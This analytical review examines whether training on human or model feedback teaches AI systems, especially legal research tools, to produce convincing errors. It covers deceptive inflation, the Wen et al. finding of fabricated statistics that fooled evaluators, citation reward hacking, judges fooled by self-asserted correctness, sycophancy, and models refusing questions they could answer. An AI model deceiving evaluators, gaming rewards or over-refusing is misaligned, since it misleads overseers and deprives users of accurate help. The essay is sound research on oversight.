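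Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and O(s) the part of it that the evaluator sees. Let B(s′ | O(s)) be the probability that the evaluator then gives to each sequence s′ that might have occurred. The evaluator's estimate of the value is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum covers every possible s′. With unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, which need not have the highest average G.

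Lang and colleagues prove that when a trained model's behaviour differs from the best possible behaviour, the model must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the model's work more than they would overestimate the best possible behaviour, and gives it a higher score. In overjustification, the model's work is worse than the best possible behaviour would produce, but the evaluator underestimates it less, for example because the model fills the log with detail that nobody wants.

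Both can occur with legal citations, as another invented example shows. A supported citation is worth 1, an unsupported one −2, and an admission that the model found no authority 0. The evaluator doesn't open opinions and assumes that a share h of plausible citations are unsupported. Every plausible citation then looks to be worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−2) = 1 − 3h.

If h is 10%, this is 0.7. When no case supports the claim, the model scores 0 for admitting that and 0.7 for citing a real case that does not support the claim, although that citation is worth −2. This is deceptive inflation, and it scores higher than the admission as long as the evaluator thinks fewer than a third of plausible citations are bad. An evaluator who read the opinion would prefer the admission.

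Now suppose that a case does support the claim, and the model can show this by quoting the relevant passage, though the extra length reduces the answer's value by 0.2. The plain citation is worth 1 but appears to be worth 0.7, while the longer answer is worth 0.8 and appears to be worth 0.8. Training therefore favours the longer answer, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues treat this as a failure, but many lawyers would welcome it because a genuine quotation makes it quicker to check that the case supports the claim.

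The proof shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how strong it is in a commercial model. It assumes unlimited comparisons, and the experiments use very simple environments with a simulated evaluator. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between G_obs and G would close if the evaluator knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but they consider this unrealistic. Making evaluators more suspicious is a poor substitute for that knowledge. In the example, an evaluator who thought 40% of citations were bad would prefer an admission of ignorance even to a sound citation, unless the model quoted the passage.

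### Missed errors before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2025) tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing to people. Evaluators judged answers that a model had given before and after training, without knowing which were which. This is close to the test needed to show whether training selects for convincing errors.

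One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built for this task and another with a general reward model built from people's preferences between chatbot answers. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems, and the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

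For QuALITY, the researchers hired 45 people with experience in reading and question-answering, including teachers, writers and editors, and kept the 35 who judged accurately enough in a training round. These evaluators could see the passage but had only three minutes per question. For APPS, ten experienced Python programmers could run their own tests and spent about nine minutes on each program.

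Evaluators approved more of the answers given after training, but those answers were not correct more often. The missed-error rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, rose in all three experiments.

| Task and reward | Missed-error rate before | Missed-error rate after | Increase in points | Evaluators who made more mistakes after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 71% |
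| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 76% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 90% |

The last column counts mistakes in both directions, including correct answers that evaluators rejected.

Less effort by the evaluators does not explain the increase. The QuALITY evaluators used their full three minutes with both the original and the trained model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A change in which questions the model got wrong probably doesn't explain it either, because for 200 of the 250 questions in each comparison, Wen and colleagues chose cases where both versions of the model were right or both were wrong.

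Training changed the wrong answers. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its evidence looked better, even when it was invented. In an argument about open-access publishing, the trained model gave many economic statistics, marked as quotations. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct," but Wen and colleagues classify the statistics as fabricated. A program that searched the source text for the quoted words could have caught this, so some of the newly convincing errors were hard to detect only for a hurried reader.

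In programming, the trained model wrote denser code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on tests they wrote themselves. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure let evaluators find the error.

The researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct, using the right answer for QuALITY and all the tests for APPS. Accuracy improved, and the missed-error rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the increase, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

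### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They re-ran the QuALITY training with the general reward model and at first got the original pattern, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models almost always gave the same letter, A or B, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen's group had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

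The code kept only the opening of each story, up to 482 tokens, although the model could read 4,096. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, it judged that they did not for 86% to 88% of the examples. The reward model received only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, with none of the story. In most cases, therefore, the model couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model had no way to check any answer, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

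Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and instructed the model to reason before answering and the reward model to treat quotations as unreliable unless a program had matched them to the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

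Another run kept the newer model and the new instructions but went back to the shortened stories, again withholding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near 50%, so the full story was necessary for the large improvement. However, even with the shortened stories, reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. This conflicts with the critique's summary, which attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text. The newer model, the new instructions or both were enough to remove it, and Chandna and colleagues did not test them separately.

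The critique's two larger gaps are that it re-ran only one of the three experiments and had no people judge the new model's answers. The model's higher accuracy does not show that its remaining wrong answers are easy to spot, but it does reduce the harm they can do. Suppose the missed-error rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. Out of every 100 answers, evaluators would accept about 24 wrong ones before the corrected training (46.7% of 51) and about 20 afterwards (70.2% of 28), even though each wrong answer would be more convincing.

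The programming result has held up better. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit of 384 tokens on the model's programs may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. However, this result has the weakest statistical support, because with ten programmers a difference of that size would arise by chance almost one time in twenty.

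Wen's group replied that the flaws were deliberate. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have too little time to check every answer against a long document. They still call the deception unintended because they had not instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They also argued that shortened inputs are common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

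Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper presents its setup as standard and does not mention these features. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive the story's opening, so a reader could not have learned much from the table.

Wen et al. have a point about evaluators who lack time, which could explain why the reward model sees only part of the story. It doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that answers the question. A legal research tool with retrieval usually has the opinion, even if the person rating its answer never opens it. Neither version of the experiment tested an answering model that had the full text with an evaluator that did not.

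### When the evaluator has not read the opinion

At an hour per opinion, a rater comparing two legal memos with a dozen citations each would need several days to read every case. A rater who skips this reading is in much the same position as the reward model in the original QuALITY experiment. Such a rater can judge whether the argument is clear, the law sounds right and the citations look appropriate, but not whether the cases support the claims.

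Paying raters to read the cited opinions may not be enough if the reward model receives only the question and the answer, because it then has to predict their ratings without the text they used. It may learn that answers about certain subjects or in a certain style tend to be wrong, but it can't check a new citation against the opinion itself.

Even a weaker effect than the one in the original experiment could cancel the benefit of a filter. In the earlier example, where a filter removes 60 fabricated citations, the benefit disappears if the share of unsupported citations that lawyers miss rises by 7.5 percentage points. That is less than a third of the increase that Wen's group measured on QuALITY. No one has measured the change for legal citations, so this calculation shows only how large it would have to be.

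*Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between answers from AI systems that search the web. Users, who may not have checked the citations, preferred answers with more citations that supported the claims, but also those with more irrelevant ones. The statistical weights were almost the same, at 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. The irrelevant citations included some to loosely related sources and some where the claim differed subtly from what the source said. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Training a model on such choices would reward it almost as much for adding an irrelevant citation as for adding a supporting one.

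In *SciArena* (2025), researchers compared answers to scientific questions and, unlike ordinary web users, clearly favoured answers with relevant citations attached to the right claims. They had access to the cited sources, but they were also experts, so this difference does not show how much access alone would help.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined 12,249 of the SciArena choices and found that researchers slightly preferred answers with fewer citations but a wider range of sources. In a second, much smaller set of choices, experts penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Readers can spot such a mismatch without opening a source, and the study did not measure whether the sources supported the claims.

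Hou and colleagues also had four language models make the same choices, since developers often use models in place of human raters. The models had no access to the sources, yet all four favoured a wider range of citations more strongly than the researchers did. An increase of one standard deviation in range raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points among the models, compared with 1.8 among the researchers. A legal model could get higher ratings from such a judge by citing several different cases, whether or not they supported its claims.

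### Evidence from other training experiments

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its answers the top rating. On a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. Paltering is the closest of these to a hidden legal error. For example, a brief can accurately quote a court's summary of the losing side's argument but mislead readers by presenting it as the law.

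The results are more extreme when the reward is persuasion itself. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied models rewarded only for changing another party's belief. On a test set named after the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six when that party was stubborn. Anyone able to check these claims might have caught them easily. A reward that depends on belief can therefore also increase detectable errors if nothing in the training exposes them.

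Ordinary training does not always have such effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a published reward model and found that its accuracy and expressed confidence did not change. When they corrected the reward by adding a penalty for long answers, the answers became shorter but also more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right.

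Developers can also substantially reduce a known bias such as sycophancy, though post-training can evidently increase it too. According to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), sycophantic agreement fell about tenfold from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, two 70-billion-parameter Meta models that differ only in their post-training. It grew 3.6-fold from a smaller model, Mistral 7B, to a version further trained on preferences.

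The improvement from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 is encouraging, but sycophancy is easier to measure than misdescription of cases. A developer can test for sycophancy by stating a false belief in the question and seeing whether the model agrees, but someone has to read the cases to find out whether a model misdescribes them. Even so, developers do not always catch sycophancy in time. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. *One Bias After Another* (2026), whose concerns include sycophancy and overconfidence, still found biases in leading reward models, though its methods reduced some of those biases.

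### Can evaluators get help?

If evaluators cannot check answers well enough, developers can try to help them. One method is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person or another model decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. Khan and colleagues had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used stories from the QuALITY dataset that the judges could not read in full. The judges used a tool that marked which quotations came from the story.

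Wen's group cited this work to justify withholding the story from their reward model, but they left out the opposing debater and the quotation tool. Chandna and colleagues restored the distinction between verified and unverified quotations in their new instructions. This may partly explain why the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, even with shortened stories, but they also switched to a newer model, and their experiments cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

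Debate resembles litigation, where the other side has a strong motive to find errors. But it depends on the opponent looking for them, and opposing counsel in the Pennsylvania case flagged only one quotation. Both debating models could also confidently misread the same opinion, and a judge without the text would have no way to tell.

A simpler aid is a critique in which a model lists possible faults in an answer before the evaluator rates it. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues applied it to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Wen and colleagues point out that most research on aids such as critiques, breaking up tasks and generating test cases has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, though they name Saunders and colleagues as an exception.

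The tests of citation checkers described earlier suggest that a legal critique could catch many unsupported citations, but none measured whether the output helped a human evaluator. A critique could also do harm, because an evaluator who read one of GPT-5's confident defences of a wrong page number instead of the page itself would probably be more confident in the error than with no help.

Researchers can also train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany false answers. In earlier research, probes detected wrong programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately built to misbehave. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own trained model, it did little better than chance. If errors become convincing as a by-product of training, the model may have no distinct internal sign of deceit for a probe to detect.

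Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the model about what they cannot see, or combining many cheap ratings with some expensive ones based on full information. The citation example gives a rough idea of how much reading the second approach might need. An unsupported citation scores 0.7 if the evaluator does not open the opinion and −2 if they do. If evaluators open a share r of the opinions, its average score is

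0.7 × (1 − r) − 2r = 0.7 − 2.7r.

This falls below 0, the score for admitting ignorance, once r exceeds about 26%, so evaluators would have to read only about a quarter of the opinions. But the reward model would need the opinions too. Without them, it could not tell which citations had lost marks for being unsupported, and would tend to score a sound citation the same as an unsupported one that looked just like it.

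## What happens to other errors when training targets fabricated citations?

A reward model cannot distinguish a real case from an invented one unless someone looks up the citations. Ordinary post-training often doesn't include this check, so developers who want to train a model to stop inventing cases have to add one. The effect on other errors depends on what the check covers.

### Citations that nobody looked up

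In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi tested whether invented citations are an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. An answer with sources looks well supported, and an invented source looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check it. Naboulsi publicly filed his hypotheses and methods before querying any model.

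His 900 questions are split equally among American federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concern well-known works, a third concern real but rarely cited works, and a third have no correct citation. He put them to twelve checkpoints, or saved versions, of open-weight models, four from each of three model families. In each family, the four were the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and three successive stages of post-training. Each checkpoint answered each question under four instructions, giving 43,200 answers.

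The clearest result came when Naboulsi changed only the instruction. Asking the post-trained checkpoints for at least two academic citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. In the base checkpoints, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, mostly because they stopped citing anything. Length does not explain the rise, since only 45% of the post-trained checkpoints' answers contained fabricated citations when he asked for equally long answers without mentioning sources. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints and found almost the same rise after post-training. The one base model among them, Qwen2.5-72B, also fabricated far more when asked for sources, and he could not explain why.

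Part of the effect comes from how he counted. He classed an answer as fabricated if even one of its citations was, and asking for sources raised the average from 0.87 to 1.48 citations per answer. When he held the number of citations constant in the analysis of fifteen checkpoints, the effect shrank greatly but did not disappear.

Fabrication also rose from one stage of training to the next. On questions about rarely cited works, an estimated 4.8% of answers from the base checkpoints contained a fabricated citation, compared with 56.7% from the final ones. Most of the increase appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This stage uses no reward, so evaluators' approval cannot have directly caused that part of the increase, although someone may have chosen the examples because they looked well sourced.

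Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for rarely cited works, where a source exists but the model probably does not remember it. The prediction failed: with twelve checkpoints the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and with fifteen it was slightly in the opposite direction. The first test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered. The second had an 83% chance, so its null result is stronger evidence against the prediction.

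He also built a simple preference model that scored answers only on how many citations they had, whether the format was right, and whether the cited authors and venues looked plausible. It scored the final checkpoint's answer above the base model's in 86% of 3,600 pairs. In the 904 pairs where both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, close to chance. The preference model was therefore rewarding the number of citations rather than convincing detail. This does not show what people would choose, but users in Search Arena also preferred answers with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant.

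Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". A model that follows instructions well but cannot look anything up might also invent sources on request, even if training never rewarded it for doing so. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change only the reward during training.

### Weak legal labels and no test of support

The legal results are less certain than the academic and medical ones. An automated lookup searched several databases, including CourtListener. A language model with web search, but no access to CourtListener, then judged the citations that the lookup had not confirmed. The model accepted 57% of the legal citations it reviewed, compared with 34% of the academic and 27% of the medical ones. It decided almost half of the legal citations after a single lookup of its own, and called 90% of those real.

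A single web search may confirm that a case with the cited name exists without confirming the volume and page. Under Naboulsi's rules, a real name with another case's number is a fabrication, so he may have undercounted fabricated legal citations. He leaves this problem unresolved. He alone hand-labelled the citations used to test the judge, and the judge's standards shifted partway through the work. The differences between instructions are more reliable than the absolute percentages.

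The study also provides no evidence about unsupported citations. Naboulsi had planned to count real works cited for claims they do not support, and considered them a clearer sign of reward hacking than invented works, because a model that cites a real work has shown that it can produce one. But the judge never used the label for these citations, so the count was zero. That zero cannot mean that every real source supported its claim. A model that switched from inventing cases to misdescribing real ones would have looked more honest in this study.

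### Why guessing pays

Evaluators who check answers can still encourage models to invent them through the way they score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who thinks a guess has probability p of being right can expect p points on average from guessing and zero from leaving a blank, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

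"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine score answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Under right-or-wrong scoring, guessing is the better strategy even for a model with retrieval when its search finds nothing useful.

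Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should say it does not know.

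Kalai and colleagues also argue that some fabrication begins before post-training. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect a base model's error rate to be at least as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. The volume and page number of an obscure decision are much the same kind of fact. Post-training can reduce or preserve these errors. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions, so Naboulsi's results do not show that such training always makes models less truthful.

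Instructions can change how often a model guesses without giving it new knowledge. When Naboulsi told models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. Chen and colleagues found in their LegalCiteBench tests of American case law that a similar instruction reduced some confident fabrication but did not make the citations more correct. For a lawyer, fewer invented cases are an improvement even if the model finds no more real ones.

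### One legal question under three rewards

These arguments depend on what the evaluator counts as a right answer. In Robers v. United States, for example, the Supreme Court held that a lender that receives the house securing a fraudulently obtained loan has not yet recovered any part of its money. Westlaw's tool got this question wrong.

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions like this with one of three rewards: approval from an evaluator who reads the answer but no cases, an existence check on every citation, or a support check.

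| The model's answer | Approval alone | Existence check | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", citing an invented decision | Likely to pass | Fails | Fails |
| "Yes", citing a real case on another subject | Likely to pass | Passes | Fails |
| "Yes", citing Robers | Likely to pass | Passes | Fails, if the checker reads the holding correctly |
| "A fraudster must compensate the lender for its losses", citing Robers | May pass | Passes | Passes |
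| "No", citing Robers | Likely to pass | Passes | Passes |

Training on approval alone can leave all the wrong answers in place. The existence check removes the invented decision but rewards the other two wrong answers as much as the right one. The support check can remove all three, but it also passes the fourth, which is true and properly cited yet does not answer the question.

The right answer passes every check, so the choice of reward matters most when the model doesn't know the answer. It can then admit this or take a chance. Suppose a pass scores 1, a fail scores −1 and an admission of ignorance scores 0. Let q be the probability that the model's citation is sound, and m the checker's missed-error rate for unsound ones. If the checker passes every sound citation, citing a case scores on average

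q + (1 − q) × (2m − 1).

Citing a case beats admitting ignorance when q is greater than (1 − 2m) / (2 − 2m). With a perfect checker, the model should cite a case only if it is more than 50% sure. GPT-5 missed about 17% of the unsupported statements in the tests by Liu and colleagues, and at that rate the threshold falls to about 40%. At Claude Opus 4.8's rate of 34%, it falls to about 25%. If the checker misses at least half of the unsound citations, the model should always cite something.

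A developer can compensate for a weak checker by raising the penalty. With a missed-error rate of 70%, like that of the lawyers in the earlier example, a penalty larger than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points, would again make admitting ignorance worthwhile when q is low enough. But no penalty is large enough with an existence check, because the check accepts every real case, so m is 1 for any model that can name a real case. Training with an existence check therefore discourages a model from inventing cases without encouraging it to admit that it has found none.

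### Checks on form and existence in legal models

In the legal experiments, the results depended heavily on what the check tested. Sahoo and Shenk's reward tested only whether a citation had the right form. The average number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. In 84 answers they examined after training, a program found 12 case names, all of which passed the check. Five of the 12 were Boxx v. Long. Another, Bowers v. Hardy, resembles the Supreme Court case Bowers v. Hardwick.

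A lawyer reading quickly might accept Bowers v. Hardy because it looks familiar, but a search would expose it. Some of the other odd names may be harmless. "Shoe v. Washington" could be a fragment of a correct reference to International Shoe v. Washington. Sahoo and Shenk warn that someone has to compare each name with the full answer and a case database before calling it a hallucination.

Database lookups can also accept false citations. After Naboulsi found that his had done so, he had the judge review 6,852 citations the lookup had marked as real, and the judge rejected 27% of them. In a hand-checked sample, the judge was wrong about roughly a fifth of the citations it called fabricated, but many of its rejections were probably correct. Some of the citations the lookup wrongly accepted combined one work's details with another's identifier. A model rewarded for passing such a lookup could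 learn to produce fabricated citations of this kind.

When Hu and colleagues used an accurate existence check, the model diluted its false citations by repeating genuine statutes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues went further in their Thai experiment, where a citation could earn up to 0.5 points for appearing among the retrieved statutes and up to 1 point for matching the statutes in the reference answer. Scoring the match prevents a model from passing by citing just any real statute, which is the main weakness of an existence check, but it does not test whether the model describes the statute correctly.

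### Do models become more accurate, vaguer or more cautious?

Researchers outside law have trained models with rewards that are closer to a support check. Most of this work uses questions about general facts, such as people and places, so it can test the reasoning but can't settle the legal question.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the scoring from the example above, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. The study trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and refusals from about 8% to 24%. About two-thirds of the fall in wrong answers therefore corresponds to more refusals and a third to more correct answers.

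When they scored refusals the same as wrong answers, the model got slightly more questions right (60.3%) but almost stopped refusing, and 39.5% of its answers were wrong. Kalai and colleagues predict this behaviour. At the other extreme, giving half a point for every refusal reduced wrong answers further, to 15.8%, but raised refusals to 33.7% and lowered correct answers to about 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, with the best results from moderate rewards for refusing.

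The closest experiment to a support check is in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* by Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind LegalCiteBench. To compute the reward, they retrieve web documents and use a second model to check whether the answer contradicts them. An answer scores 0 if it contains any contradiction and 1 otherwise, even if it is "I don't know". They also tested two other rewards on the same model, Qwen3-8B: a quality rating from a judge model, and the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. The table shows the average results on two sets of long answers and two sets of short ones.

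| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Quality rating by a model | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| No contradiction with the documents | 37.5% | 27.6% |

The quality rating measures only approval, and it made the long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a more blatant failure, in which a model learned to assert that its answers were correct and its judge sometimes gave those answers high scores. The average score fell when the researchers regraded 3,082 of 4,096 answers with instructions not to reward such claims.

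With the share-of-claims reward, the model became more accurate but vaguer. It could raise the share by adding true statements that nobody had asked for, or by replacing details with generalities. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The no-contradiction reward left this score almost unchanged, at 53.9, and in biographies the model kept its correct claims while dropping most of the false ones. But when Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for departing from the original model, the model started giving very short answers, which contain few errors because they contain few claims.

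*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found the same problem with general statements and largely fixed it by adding a reward for relevance. Accuracy rose by 23.1 percentage points, and judges preferred the new answers over the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons. A relevance reward may not always be enough. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-tested several methods and found that, for each one that writes long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant claims. One of these methods, FactGRPO, had a relevance term, but its factuality term outweighed it.

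Even an error-free checker checks only what its instructions cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its original version when strong judges scored answers against a list of criteria, but lost when judges of the same kind compared whole answers. Qualities missing from the list, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness, could get worse. A legal checklist that covers the correct rule and a supporting case, but not whether the answer overstates the holding, could have the same effect.

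A vague answer is usually less dangerous to a lawyer than a false one. The fourth answer in the Robers example does not misstate the law, and a lawyer who needs a yes or no will notice that it gives neither. The risk is greater in a long memo, where several accurate but general paragraphs can make an unanswered question hard to notice.

None of these experiments measured whether people found the remaining errors harder to spot. Wei et al. came nearest, showing that three different judging models gave similar results and that high-confidence answers were less often wrong after training, but they did not test whether people could catch the mistakes. The experiment by Wen et al., described in the previous section, did test this with people, but it did not use a reward designed to remove false claims.

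### Can training reduce hidden errors too?

The lack of human tests matters less if the number of errors falls far enough. If training halves the number of errors, the share that readers miss has to more than double before they are worse off.

The biographies show how large this margin can be. Training with the no-contradiction reward cut the average biography from 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct, to 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. Wrong claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. If readers had missed more than about 24% of the 21, they would now miss fewer even if they missed all 5. Evaluators in Wen et al.'s experiment missed 30% to 47% of errors before the model was trained, although they were judging different material.

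In the CRAG experiment, wrong answers fell by a factor of 2.2. In the three experiments by Wen et al., the missed-error rate rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. If training for truthfulness raised the missed-error rate by as much, readers would still accept about 30% fewer wrong answers than before. There is no obvious reason to expect such a large increase, because truthfulness rewards do not depend on whether an answer persuades anyone.

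Better use of sources and more readiness to refuse could reduce both kinds of citation error. A model that can detect when it has no authority for a claim can avoid both inventing a case and stretching a real one. Naboulsi found some evidence that models contain the information needed to do this. He trained a probe on the internal activity of an eight-billion-parameter model, and it ranked a fabricated citation above a real one about 89% of the time on questions it had not seen. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The 89% result does not show that the model itself can identify fake citations, and Naboulsi did not test real citations that fail to support a claim.

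Whether a source supports a legal claim is harder to check than a date in a biography. The reward used by Chen and colleagues penalises contradictions, so it can miss a citation that neither supports nor contradicts the claim. It would probably miss An's citation of Terramar, a decision on another subject. A legal version would have to check whether the cited passage supports the claim, and penalise the citation if the passage does not address it.

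A model that refuses more often can also withhold correct answers. After training with the no-contradiction reward, Qwen3-8B refused to answer 55% of the questions on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%, but the share of all questions it got right fell slightly. When the researchers made it answer everything, it did as well as it had before training, so it had been refusing some questions it could have answered correctly. A lawyer who reads "I found no authority" may search elsewhere, or may conclude that there is none and leave a contrary decision out of the brief. A count of bad citations would not include that omission.

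Errors that the checker itself misses are a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by training with one model and measuring the results with another, which applied the stricter test of whether the evidence supported each claim. But two models can still misread the same opinion in the same way. Suppose a developer trained a legal model against a checker as good as GPT-5 was in the tests by Liu and colleagues, and the training removed every unsupported citation that the checker could catch. About 17 of every 100 unsupported citations would remain, and a law firm that used the same checker on its briefs would find none of them.
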